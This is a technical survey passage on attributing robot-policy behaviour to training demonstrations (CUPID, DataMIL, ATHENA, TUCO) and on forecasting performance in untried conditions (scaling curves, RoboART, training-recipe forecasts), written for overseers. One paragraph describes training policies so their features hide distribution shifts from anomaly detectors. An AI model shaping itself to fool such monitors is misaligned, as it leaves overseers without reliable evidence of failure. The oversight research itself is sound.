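Suppose an arm learns a single number, the height at which it carries cups. Nine demonstrations use 10 centimetres and one uses 20. With a loss of half the squared error, training gives the average, 11 centimetres. The gradient for the unusual demonstration is $11-20=-9$ and the Hessian is 1, so its influence on the height is 9. The formula predicts that leaving out this demonstration would lower the height by $9/10$ of a centimetre, to 10.1, while retraining without it would give 10. With 99 ordinary demonstrations instead of nine, the predicted change would be 0.099 centimetres and the true change 0.1.

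### From single actions to the outcome of a run

An overseer usually cares more about whether a run succeeds than about the probability of one action. But success also depends on how objects move and respond, and engineers rarely have a formula for that. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) avoids needing one by combining influence functions with rollouts.

The method starts with what they call action influence. Take an action $a'$ that the policy chose after observation $o'$ during a rollout, and a recorded pair $(o,a)$ from a demonstration. The action influence is the effect of giving the recorded pair more weight on the log-probability of the policy's action:

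$$A\big((o',a'),(o,a)\big) = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a'\mid o')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(o,a)$$

A positive value means that the recorded pair made the policy's action more likely, but we can't tell from the value alone whether the action was good.

Performance influence is the effect of giving a whole demonstration $\xi$ more weight on the expected return $J$. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its starting situation, of each action, and of how the world responds to each action. The network's weights affect only the action probabilities, so the unknown physics drops out when we differentiate the logarithm of this product:

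$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{(o',a')\in\tau}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid o')\Big]$$

Putting this gradient into the influence formula gives the performance influence as a sum of action influences, weighted by each run's return:

$$P(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(o',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(o,a)\in\xi} A\big((o',a'),(o,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, assumed to be the same for every rollout, and the return $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. Agia and colleagues estimate $P(\xi)$ by averaging over rollouts of the policy.

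Suppose there are two rollouts, one successful and one failed. A demonstration's action influences add up to 0.6 on the successful rollout and 0.9 on the failed one. Leaving out the constant factor $1/T$, its score is

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.9}{2} = -0.15$$

Giving this demonstration more weight would make the actions in both rollouts more likely, but the effect would be larger for the failed rollout. The method therefore predicts that removing the demonstration would improve the policy. A second demonstration with totals of −0.2 and −0.7 would score $(-0.2+0.7)/2 = 0.25$. Giving it more weight would make the successful actions slightly less likely and the failed ones much less likely, so it is worth keeping.

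Engineers can use the scores to remove the lowest-ranked demonstrations from a dataset or to choose the highest-ranked from a new batch. The calculation takes about as much compute as training the policy.

The method also needs several approximations. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so Agia and colleagues use a random projection to compress each gradient to 4,000 numbers. A diffusion policy also has no simple formula for the probability of its actions, so they use the average squared size of the network's noise prediction instead. Earlier work on image generators had found that this measure tracks the effects of removing data more closely than the training loss does. Agia and colleagues first tried the training loss, but the recorded steps it ranked as most influential rarely resembled the rollout steps they were supposed to explain.

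### What CUPID's selections achieved

Agia and colleagues tested the method on three tasks from RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark with 300 demonstrations per task from people of varying skill. They used 100 rollouts to score the demonstrations, then retrained policies on the selected ones.

The amount of data the policies needed varied widely between tasks. On Lift, the easiest task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance. On Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. On Transport, in which two arms must coordinate, a policy trained on fewer than a third of the demonstrations succeeded more often than the published diffusion policy, despite having less than a tenth as many parameters. That result came from CUPID-Quality, a variant that gives equal weight to performance influence and to a penalty for demonstrations with erratic influence scores.

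RoboMimic also labels each demonstration by quality. DemInf, a rival method, kept demonstrations with better labels than those CUPID kept, but policies trained on CUPID's selection performed as well or better. An overseer who judged a dataset by how skilled its demonstrations look could therefore misjudge the policy trained on it.

On a real arm, the scores came from 25 rollouts per task. The most informative test for causal confusion involved pulling a book from a shelf. If the book stood alone, the demonstrator pulled it out horizontally. If another book lay on top, the demonstrator pulled vertically to keep the upper book from falling. The 120 demonstrations were divided as follows:

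| Scene | Background | Pull | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book alone | White | Horizontal | 60 |
| Another book on top | White | Vertical | 20 |
| Another book on top | Dark | Vertical | 40 |

Three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background showed a horizontal pull. With that background, the trained policy often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, and it succeeded in 44% of tests. A method that learned to tell failed rollouts from successful ones appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, which was present but did not cause them. CUPID gave low scores to the white-background demonstrations of horizontal pulls because they had made the failing actions more likely. After curation, the policy succeeded in 84% of tests. All the tests used a white background, so the policy may still rely on the background to some extent.

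In another task, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Eighty demonstrations slid the bin into place, and 40 first picked it up and moved it. Before testing, the researchers changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but was invisible to the camera. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time, so methods that compare successes with failures had no successes to compare. CUPID could still lower the scores of the demonstrations that had led to sliding, and policies trained on its selections succeeded in 84 to 88% of tests. CUPID-Quality did badly on both the bin and the bookshelf because it treated demonstrations with more varied movements as poor ones.

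For tying a rope around a cleat, CUPID improved success by 38%, averaged over removing old demonstrations and choosing new ones. Demonstrations selected with a small diffusion policy for the rope and bin tasks also improved $\pi_0$ when the researchers fine-tuned it on them. This suggests that the scores partly reflect properties of the demonstrations that affect more than one kind of network, and that $\pi_0$'s extensive pretraining did not prevent poor demonstrations from harming its performance.

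### Replacing rollouts with demonstrations

CUPID requires someone to run the robot and record the outcomes. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj et al., 2025) instead defines good behaviour as low loss on a small set of new demonstrations of the target task, and uses this measure to choose demonstrations from large collections recorded for other purposes.

Their method is based on datamodels. A datamodel takes a list of training examples and predicts how well a policy trained on exactly those examples would perform. In the simplest kind, each example has a fixed score, and the prediction is the sum of the scores. Suppose policies trained on demonstrations A and B, A and C, and B and C achieve success rates of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. Scores of 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C fit all three results, so the datamodel would predict 0.8 for a policy trained on all three demonstrations.

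Dass and colleagues estimate the scores in two ways. The first trains many policies on random subsets and fits the scores by regression, as in this example. For Meta-World, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks, they trained 10,000 small policies in about 60 to 70 GPU-hours and reused them for every task. Training that many policies is impractical when the networks are large. The second calculates how the final loss would change if a training example had slightly more weight during the actual training steps. It needs no Hessian and doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum, but it covers only the last 100 steps to save computation. It takes three to five times as long as ordinary training. For about 300,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, it took three to four days on four GPUs.

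Cowling's results suggest that loss may be a poor substitute for success. Dass and colleagues checked the substitution on four Meta-World tasks by also estimating scores from rollouts. Policies trained on data selected by loss succeeded only slightly less often than those trained on data selected using rollouts. But about three quarters of the Meta-World data came from a reinforcement learning agent that averaged 21% success, so selecting by loss may only have required separating clearly useful data from clearly poor data. On ten LIBERO tasks, where people had provided all the demonstrations, DataMIL averaged 37.8% success, compared with 36.4% for the best competing method, which selects data by similarity, and 27.7% for training on all the data.

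The highest- and lowest-ranked recordings from Open X-Embodiment often looked alike, with the same robot and similar scenes. Dass and colleagues suggest that recordings of similar situations can have opposite effects on a policy when the actions differ. If so, an overseer looking through the images would be unlikely to find the harmful recordings.

*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the calculation further by leaving out the Hessian. It scales the gradient of each recorded step to length 1 and compares it with the gradients of steps from a few successful recordings. Each step's score is its highest similarity to any of these, and a demonstration's score is the average over its steps. Taking the maximum prevents unrelated behaviour from diluting the score. For example, a recorded grasp may match a successful grasp well but have little in common with carrying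 or releasing.

The maximum can also hide conflicts. If a step has similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.6 to three successful steps, its score is 0.8, although learning from it would increase the loss on the third. The average would be about 0.27. In tests on a real arm, the maximum nevertheless distinguished good demonstrations from bad ones more accurately than the average. Lee and colleagues keep or discard whole demonstrations, because selecting single steps produced many grasps and too few of the movements leading up to a grasp.

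In simulation, Lee and colleagues' method had to separate 100 successful recordings from 100 failures. Of the steps it kept, 99.4% came from successes, and the resulting policy succeeded in 99.2% of tests. This is an easier problem than CUPID's, in which every demonstration completed the task. Lee and colleagues also specified how many recordings to keep. When no successful recordings are available, the method can use rollouts instead. For a cabinet-opening task, 5 successful and 15 failed rollouts were enough to select data that improved the policy.

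### Larger models and simulated demonstrations

CUPID's calculation takes too much compute for a VLA with billions of weights. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes less because it uses the fact that, for most layers of a network, the gradient is the product of two much shorter lists of numbers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million entries in its gradient, but ATHENA can compress each list of 1,000 before multiplying them. It then keeps only the directions in which the compressed gradients vary most, so it doesn't have to invert a large matrix. For 50 tasks with about 560,000 recorded steps, this reduced the compute from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26.

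ATHENA also changes the ranking, because tasks with large gradients can dominate a single list covering all 50 tasks. Xu and colleagues rank each demonstration once by its effect on rollouts of its own task and once by its effect on the other tasks, convert both ranks to scores between 0 and 1, and multiply the scores.

On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, $\pi_0$ averaged 30.3% success when trained on half the demonstrations, compared with 29.4% when trained on all of them. With only 5 or 10 tasks, training on half the data was worse than training on all of it. The same rankings helped $\pi_{0.5}$ more. When Xu and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked 10% of demonstrations before training, its average success rose from 41.3% to 52.5%.

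Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TUCO*, choose simulated demonstrations to train alongside a few real ones. They point out that adding up separate scores can select several demonstrations that teach the same thing. For each demonstration, they keep the full list of its influences on the rollouts. Suppose three rollouts succeeded, and three demonstrations influenced them as follows:

| Demonstration | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 | Rollout 3 | Total |
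|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

CUPID would score all three equally. TUCO splits each list into a part that follows the returns and a remainder. The first part is 0.5 for every rollout in all three lists. The remainders are 0.3, −0.3 and 0 for A and B, and −0.15, −0.15 and 0.3 for C. B's remainders match A's, so once TUCO has selected A, only C adds something new. For real robots, Zhu and colleagues use only successful rollouts, recorded from a policy trained in simulation, so the scores measure how much a demonstration supports the successes already observed.

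The four methods gave these results on real robots:

| Method | Standard for good behaviour | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataMIL | Low loss on new demonstrations | Four settings, using at most 1% of the recordings | 61%, compared with 31% for random selection |
| Quality over Quantity | Ten successful recordings | Grasping a banana, using 60 of 100 recordings | 87%, compared with 57% for the best rival |
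| ATHENA | Successful and failed rollouts | Six tasks, using two thirds of the data | 68%, compared with 60% for all the data |
| TUCO | Successful rollouts | Three tasks, using selected simulated data | 35, 65 and 80 percentage points above using all the simulated data |

These tests differ too much to rank the methods. ATHENA's 8-point advantage over a policy trained on all the data is within the 95% margin of error, which is about 11 points with 150 trials of each policy. Its advantage over a policy trained on a random two thirds of the data, which succeeded 50% of the time, is more convincing. DataMIL's success rates each come from a single training run, with 14 to 39 trials per setting. TUCO's 80-point improvement means that one of its comparison policies succeeded at most 20% of the time, so much of the simulated data must have been harmful for that task.

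### When removing several demonstrations

An influence function describes the effect of a very small change in a demonstration's weight, but engineers remove whole demonstrations, often many at once. Suppose an arm learns its carrying height by averaging ten demonstrations, five at 20 centimetres and five at 10, so it learns 15. The formula predicts that removing any one of the high demonstrations would lower the height by 0.5 centimetres. The five predictions add up to 2.5 centimetres, but removing all five demonstrations lowers the height by 5. In this example, the estimate for removing $k$ of the $n$ demonstrations is $1-k/n$ times the true change.

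This error alone would not affect the choice of demonstrations, because it is the same for all groups of equal size. Redundancy is a bigger problem. If two demonstrations show the arm reaching behind a box, removing either one may do no harm because the policy can still learn the movement from the other. Both may therefore have scores near zero, and a filter that removes the lowest-ranked demonstrations could discard both, so the policy would no longer learn the movement. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking ignores such interactions between demonstrations. TUCO's selection accounts for some of them, but it still computes influence scores with the same small-change approximation.

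### What networks and rollouts leave uncertain

The influence formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum at which the loss curves upwards in every direction. Large neural networks usually have many directions in which the loss is almost flat, and in those directions the inverse of the Hessian becomes very large. Agia and colleagues replace the Hessian with a matrix built from gradients, which rules out downward curvature, and Xu and colleagues add a small constant to keep the inverse finite. These changes make the calculation possible, but it still describes a small adjustment to one trained network, whereas retraining starts from random weights and may reach a different solution.

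The difference can be large, as it was for Cowling's SmolVLA policies with different seeds. In such cases, the effect of one demonstration is meaningful only as an average over many training runs. Agia and colleagues calculated their scores from a single trained policy to save compute, and say that using several would probably be more accurate. Lee and colleagues compared rankings from three seeds and found an agreement of 0.77, where 1 means identical rankings.

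The rollouts are also a source of uncertainty. CUPID's rankings on RoboMimic settled after 25 to 50 rollouts for the two easier tasks and 50 to 100 for Transport. More rollouts of the same kind don't help with behaviour the policy never shows. In the bin task, every rollout showed a failed slide, so the data gave no evidence of whether picking up the bin would work, and the scores would have been the same if that had failed too. The scores also applied only to a bin with the altered weight, because the rollouts used that bin. For a condition nobody has tried, an overseer would need a different kind of forecast, such as one based on how well the data cover that condition.

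### Checking the predictions by retraining

All these methods have passed one kind of test, in which researchers retrain a policy on the selected demonstrations and measure its success. Agia and colleagues trained about 500 policies this way for RoboMimic alone. Such tests can show that a ranking is useful. But an influence function is meant to predict the effect of removing a particular demonstration, and these tests don't compare that prediction with the result of retraining without it.

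That comparison is nearly impossible for single demonstrations on a real robot. If leaving one out changes a success rate near 50% by one percentage point, reducing the 95% margin of error on the difference to one point takes about 19,000 rollouts of each policy. Simulation makes that many rollouts feasible, and DataMIL's regression already uses thousands of retrained policies, although it measures their loss instead of their success.

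Groups of demonstrations are easier to check than single ones. If an overseer suspects that 20 demonstrations taught the arm to sweep glasses off the counter, engineers can retrain the policy without those 20 and, separately, without 20 others chosen at random, using several seeds for each. If the sweeping stops only when the suspected group is removed, that is good evidence that those demonstrations caused it. If it also stops when the random group is removed, the change may have come from retraining itself.

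## Forecasting behaviour in conditions not yet tried

Researchers have forecast behaviour in untested conditions from how earlier policies improved with more training data, from how unfamiliar the new scene is to the policy's own network, and most recently from the training recipe alone.

### Curves fitted to the number of environments

A scaling curve describes how performance changes with the amount of training data. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, fitted such curves for two tasks, pouring from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. People recorded about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, using different objects in each one. The researchers trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these environment-object pairs and tested them in eight new environments with new objects. Testers awarded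 up to three points for each step of the task, which gave every policy a score $S$ between 0 and 1. The fitted curve is

$$1 - S = \beta X^{\alpha}$$

where $X$ is the number of pairs and $\alpha$ is negative. On this curve, each doubling of $X$ removes the same fraction of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

For the mouse task, Lin and colleagues calculated that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. With 32 pairs the score was about 0.93, so if the curve passes through that point, each doubling of the data removes about 30% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. They left the 1,191-pair prediction for later work to check. It is for a dataset 37 times as large as their largest, and it assumes that the gap shrinks towards zero as data is added. With only six points per curve, they did not fit an extra parameter for errors that more data cannot remove. If such errors lowered the score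 by 0.02, the policy would never reach 0.99.

They did test a rule of thumb drawn from the same experiments. Performance stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations per pair, so they recommended collecting 50 in each of 32 pairs. On two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, policies trained this way had average success rates of 87.5% and 90% in new environments. The standard deviations across environments were 17 and 14 percentage points, so the average only roughly predicts the success rate in any one environment.

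The total number of demonstrations is a much worse predictor. When Lin and colleagues varied the number from 64 to 6,400 within 16 environments, performance levelled off at about 800 demonstrations. Black and colleagues held the amount of data fixed and varied the number of locations it came from between 3 and 104 (summarised in *HubEgo-100K*, 2026). Performance in unseen homes generally improved with more locations, and the policy trained on 104 locations performed almost as well as one trained on the test homes themselves.

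The relationship between the number of demonstrations and a policy's success rate in one condition may not hold in another. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) describes policies that insert a parcel with a robot hand. At normal speed, success rose from 27% to 44% to 100% as the number of demonstrations grew from 50 to 100 to 297. At twice the speed there was no such link, although every training set spanned the full range of demonstrated speeds.

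Lin and colleagues also tried forecasting from demonstrations in the new setting. They recorded 30 demonstrations in each test environment or with each test object, and measured how far the policies' actions differed from the person's. For pouring, the correlation between this error and the score was −0.98 when both environments and objects varied, but −0.73 when only the objects did. Of two ways of fine-tuning the policy's image encoder, the one with the lower error (0.0049 compared with 0.006) also had the lower score on the robot (0.72 compared with 0.90). *RACE* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulation, where validation loss ranked saved versions of a policy in roughly the wrong order when the validation recordings came from noisy rollouts.

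### Larger datasets and tighter tolerances

More recent curves cover far more data, much of it from people instead of robots. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained VLAs on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person human video. The loss on held-out human video fell in an almost exactly straight line against the logarithm of the hours. After the models were trained further on robot demonstrations, task completion on a real robot also rose steadily with the hours of video. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the loss predicts robot performance. But two quantities that both improve with more data will be correlated across five dataset sizes, even if neither adds information about the other once the amount of data is known. Comparing policies trained on the same amount of video would be a more convincing test. Cowling made that kind of comparison and found that action error added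 almost nothing.

In *$\lambda_0$*, Xu, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot with varying shares of a human movement dataset while keeping the robot demonstrations fixed. As a simple check on extrapolation, the last column below comes from a straight line fitted to their progress scores for the three smallest shares, plotted against the logarithm of the share.

| Share of human data | Measured task progress | Fitted line |
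|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| 10% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 72.1% | 72.0% |
| 50% | 76.4% | 75.4% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 78.8% |

The line would have predicted the result for four times as much data to within 2 points. Some of this precision is probably luck, since each measured figure averages 40 trials. The tasks and starting positions stayed the same, so this is a forecast about more data, not a new setting. Progress also includes credit for partly completed tasks. With all the data, the robot averaged 80.4% progress but finished the task in only 62.5% of trials. The $\lambda_0$ team fitted its own curve to validation loss and cautions that fits from single training runs do not show how far they can be extrapolated.

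Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, studied a change that makes the task itself harder. In simulation, they trained an arm to put a peg in a hole with between 4 and 10 millimetres of clearance. For each clearance, they fitted the failure rate with a power law in the number of demonstrations $N$. Doubling the data cuts failures by 39% at 10 millimetres but by only 12% at 4. A second formula gives the demonstrations needed for a chosen success rate at clearance $P$:

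$$\log N = \frac{m}{P-c} + n$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are fitted constants, and $c$ is a limit that remains however much data is added. For the peg, $c$ is 2.35 millimetres. Xu and colleagues found that $c$ depends on the whole system, and that a wrist camera or a better demonstrator lowers it.

With logarithms to base 2, which make the two formulas agree, 90% success requires roughly 2,000 to 3,000 demonstrations at 10 millimetres and more than 20 million at 4 millimetres. The training sets typically had between 200 and 2,000 demonstrations, so the larger figure is too far outside that range to be a usable estimate, but it suggests that the approach will not work at 4 millimetres. The second formula's close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the points it fits were extrapolated from the power laws. Each point came from one training run and was scored by averaging the run's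 three best evaluations, which would tend to inflate the success rates.

Real-robot curves have even wider errors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that varied data bring consistent gains, but that robot studies have not yet established universal exponents or a reliable link between loss and success.

### A separate curve for each kind of change

An overseer usually wants to know about particular changes, such as a new tablecloth or dimmer lighting. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, fit a curve to each one. They start from a dataset in which every demonstration varies one factor. To measure the value of, say, the demonstrations with varied lighting and table texture, they remove these from the data, then add them back in stages and train a new policy at each stage. They test each policy in conditions outside the training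 data and fit

$$\hat\Phi(n) = 1 - a\,(n + m)^{b}$$

where $\hat\Phi(n)$ is the predicted success rate, $n$ is the number of these demonstrations included, $m$ is the number of all the others, $a$ is positive and $b$ negative.

In one real task, an arm had to open a drawer, put a computer mouse inside and close it. The dataset had 180 demonstrations, 60 of them with varied lighting or table texture. If the policy succeeded in 4 of 12 trials without those 60 and in 6 of 12 with them, fitting the curve to the two points would give $b \approx -0.71$ and a forecast of 63% success after 100 more demonstrations of this kind. One more success in the second set of trials would raise the forecast to 75%, and one fewer would lower it to 50%. Zha and colleagues use about four points per curve, which reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

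Curves fitted to drawer-task results from 0 to 60 demonstrations almost perfectly predicted the success rates measured later, when more demonstrations had been collected, at 80 and 160. A forecast for towel folding, with varied camera positions and extra objects, also matched the results. But each policy was tested in only about 15 trials, so the 95% margin of error on each rate is around 25 percentage points, and a much less accurate forecast could also have appeared correct. Extra data was collected only for the factors with the steepest predicted gains, so the forecasts for the other factors were not tested.

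The curves were still useful for deciding which demonstrations to record. After 100 extra drawer demonstrations that varied lighting and table texture, the policy succeeded in 66.7% of trials, compared with 33.3% when the extra demonstrations were spread across all the factors in proportion to their predicted gains. In simulation, where each policy ran thousands of trials, the method averaged 66.9% success over five tasks, compared with 58.5% for the best competing method.

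Long-range forecasts were less accurate. In a simulated peg task that began with 480 demonstrations, adding 20 for the most promising factors gave 67.1% success, while adding 500 gave 56.5%. The formula cannot predict such a drop because $b$ is negative, which means predicted success can only rise with more data. Zha and colleagues suggest that performance had levelled off and that the measurements were noisy. Each policy was tested in 4,800 trials, so any noise more likely came from differences between training runs than from the trials themselves.

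Zha and colleagues also built curves from the policies' embeddings, which requires new photographs but no robot runs. For each opening image from the new conditions, they found the most similar training image in the policy's embedding space, then averaged the similarities. In three simulated tasks with 100 extra demonstrations, choosing data with these curves gave an average success rate of 67%, compared with 69% for curves based on measured success and 64% for dividing the demonstrations equally. For $\pi_0$, a similar measure based on its attention weights identified the most valuable factors in two of three real tasks. These curves rank the factors but do not by themselves give a success rate.

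### From edited images to a success rate

RoboART, a method by Majumdar and colleagues, uses embeddings to predict the success rate itself, and works from edited photographs instead of new ones. It needs a trained policy, its training images, its success rate under normal conditions and some held-out images.

The first step is to create images of the new condition. An image-editing model receives the opening image of a held-out demonstration and a written instruction, for example to add a person near the table or turn the pink mat blue. It produces four versions, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all. Majumdar and colleagues aimed for 100 edited images per condition.

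The policy's network then turns each edited image, together with the other inputs, into an embedding. Let $\phi(o)$ be the embedding of observation $o$, and let $o_1,\dots,o_k$ be the $k$ training observations with the closest embeddings. The anomaly score is the average cosine distance to them:

$$s(o) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_i)}{\lVert\phi(o)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(o_i)\rVert}\right)$$

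Cosine distance is 0 for two vectors that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. Because the embedding comes from the policy, two images that look different to a person can have a distance near 0 if the network encodes them similarly.

The next step is to set a conformal threshold, an alarm level chosen using held-out normal data so that the false alarm rate has a known limit. If the policy succeeds at rate $R$ in normal conditions and there are $n$ held-out normal images, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)R \rceil$-th smallest of their scores. The predicted success rate in the new condition is the share of edited images whose scores do not exceed the threshold.

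Suppose the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time. A threshold chosen to match that rate would flag about 35 of 100 normal images. (The conformal formula sets the threshold at the 66th smallest score, which flags 34 and keeps the chance of flagging a new normal image at or below 35%.) If the same threshold flags 90 of 100 edited images, the predicted success rate is 10%. If it flags 40, the prediction is 60%.

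The guarantee covers only the false alarm rate on normal images. It doesn't link flagged images to failed runs, even in normal conditions. For example, the 35% of runs that fail may involve slippery objects, while the 35% of images with the highest scores show cluttered tables. The forecast for normal conditions is right by construction, so only tests in changed conditions can show whether the method works. The formula also fails for a very reliable policy. With 100 images and a success rate of 100%, the threshold would be the 101st smallest score, which doesn't exist. The threshold is then usually set to infinity, which would predict perfect success in every condition.

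### How close the forecasts came

Majumdar and colleagues checked the forecasts against their hardware trials of two policies under twelve changes. The policies were an ordinary diffusion policy and a hybrid that approached an object with a motion planner and grasped it with learned movements.

| | Hybrid policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted success rate | 0.10 | 0.19 |
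| Rank correlation, predicted and measured | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error with real images instead of edited ones | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The method correctly predicted that the change in table height would harm the hybrid policy far more than a person standing nearby would. It also predicted that the diffusion policy would be more vulnerable than the hybrid to blue light and to the height change. The researchers imitated the height change by enlarging the part of the image that contained the table.

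With 20 trials per condition, even a perfect forecast would differ from the measured success rates by up to about 9 percentage points on average across the twelve conditions. Uncertainty in the normal success rate could add a few more. The hybrid policy's error is therefore close to the lowest these tests could show, but the diffusion policy's forecasts contained real mistakes. Majumdar and colleagues describe an error of 0.19 as roughly within the noise of 20 trials, which is true of a single condition but not of an average over twelve. The paper doesn't compare either policy's error with that of a simple rule, such as predicting the same drop for every change.

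The forecast error also depends on the choice of settings. For the hybrid policy, Majumdar and colleagues report results for fifteen combinations of $k$ and the number of training images. The average error ranged from 0.10 to 0.23, with a median of 0.13, and the headline figure came from the best combination. An overseer forecasting for a new policy would have no measured rates to use in choosing a combination.

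Forecasts from photographs of the real conditions had larger errors (last row of the table) than forecasts from edited images. They used about 20 images per condition instead of 100, which makes them noisier. For the diffusion policy, the usual threshold flagged most images in the changed conditions, so the researchers corrected it by setting it as if the policy normally succeeded 80% of the time instead of 65%. An overseer who had not yet run the robot in those conditions would have had less reason to make that correction.

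The forecasts also guided further training. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 demonstrations, or an hour of data, in each of the three conditions where the hybrid policy was predicted to do worst: blue light, a blue table and the changed height. After fine-tuning on a mixture of old and new data, the policy's success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions. It also rose two- to fivefold under other colours of light and table, for which they had collected no new data. They did not fine-tune a second policy on the same amount of data from randomly chosen conditions, so the experiment shows that the new data helped but not how much the forecasts contributed. Zha and colleagues' comparison with other ways of choosing data is better evidence of that.

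### Where embedding distance should mislead

RoboART is likely to fail when a new scene resembles the training scenes but calls for a different action. Suppose the arm has learned to take the nearest cup, and in the new kitchen a blue cup stands closer than the red one it should take. If the network has learned to ignore colour, the new image may have almost the same embedding as a training image. RoboART would then predict normal success, but the arm would take the wrong cup every time. Such failures become harder to detect from the embeddings as the policy discards more information about the relevant feature.

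*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) illustrates how much anomaly detection depends on what a policy's features contain. A cloned policy failed when table colours were very different from those in training, and a detector applied to its features picked up the change, as RoboART would need. The paper then proposes training policies so that their features no longer reveal such shifts. This may make a policy more robust, but a low anomaly score would then partly reflect the training objective, so an overseer would need other evidence that the policy still works.

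Changes in dynamics, such as the hidden weight in CUPID's recycling bin, cause a similar failure. Worn gripper pads would be just as hard to detect, and running a task at twice the speed might not change the opening image at all. RoboART uses only that image, so it also cannot account for a person who reaches in halfway through or small errors that grow during the run. Majumdar and colleagues suggest scoring images from several moments in each run, but an edited recording still would not show the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

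Poor edits can make a forecast too optimistic or too pessimistic. The lighting edits changed the colours but did not move the shadows as real lamps would, which could make a condition look easier than it is. The editing model also processed the overhead and wrist camera images separately, so an added bin could have a different shape in each view. The network might respond to that mismatch, or to faint traces of the editing, and give a harmless change a high anomaly score. One way to check for this is to request an edit that should make no difference, such as recolouring a pink mat pink, and see whether the share of flagged images rises.

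Even with a perfect edit, the forecast can be too pessimistic, because a policy can work well on images unlike any in its training data. An overseer can tolerate some unnecessary warnings if the next step is a short test on the robot. A forecast of normal success deserves more suspicion, since it could mean either that the policy can handle the change or that its embeddings don't reflect it.

### Forecasts from the training recipe

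Developmental cognitive interpretability, a research agenda proposed in 2026, aims to predict behaviour before training begins, whereas RoboART requires a finished policy and a scaling curve requires several. The agenda's proponents want to model how an agent's preferences and goals change during each stage of training, then combine the stages to forecast the behaviour of agents trained in ways nobody has tried.

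So far, researchers have demonstrated this with small agents in simulated mazes. They used reinforcement learning to train each agent to reach one kind of object, such as a black plus sign, and then another, such as a red circle. They then put two different objects in a maze and recorded how often the agent chose each. The objects came in 24 combinations of colour and shape, which gives 276 possible pairs. Although each agent had trained on only two kinds of object, one at a time, its choices followed a pattern. Agents trained on red diamonds, for example, often went for other red objects.

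A single value $v$ for each kind of object described these choices well. The probability of choosing object $i$ over object $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{v_i}}{e^{v_i}+e^{v_j}}$$

If an agent chooses a red circle over a red cross 73% of the time, and a red cross over a blue cross 73% of the time, each difference in value is about 1. The formula predicts that the agent will choose the red circle over the blue cross 88% of the time, even if nobody has tested that pair. The formula couldn't describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or one that always takes the nearer object.

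The researchers then predicted the 24 values from the sequence of training goals, and their method also worked for agents trained on sequences they had left out when fitting it. This is a forecast from the training recipe, but for agents with two training stages and a choice between two objects. Extending the method to language models is still a proposal, and its proponents say nobody has directly shown that training information alone can predict changes in a language model's preferences. They have not tested robot policies. The method also learns from many agents with similar training recipes. Training that many agents takes little compute in a maze, but Zheng and colleagues used 256 GPUs for the first training stage of a single VLA.

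Persona vectors, described in research published in 2025, can help forecast how fine-tuning will change a language model before the fine-tuning begins. A persona vector is a direction in activation space associated with a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter the user. Researchers compute it by taking the model's average activations when it shows the trait and subtracting its average activations when it avoids the trait. They then measure how much further the responses in a fine-tuning dataset lie along that direction than the model's own responses to the same prompts. Datasets with a larger difference tended to produce models that showed more of the trait. Researchers could run a comparable test on a robot arm by looking for a direction associated with fast movement, using it to rank several sets of new demonstrations, and checking whether the arm moves faster after fine-tuning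 on the top-ranked sets.

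## Reading plans and goals in game-playing agents

Researchers use scaling curves and persona vectors to forecast general tendencies. They have also tried to predict an agent's next few steps, and which of two conflicting goals it will pursue. They tested these predictions on agents that play simple computer games, where it is possible to generate thousands of new levels and record every move. All these agents learned by reinforcement learning, not by copying demonstrations.

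### Four agents that push boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent moves around a grid of walls and pushes boxes onto target squares. The agent can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. A good player therefore has to plan several moves ahead.

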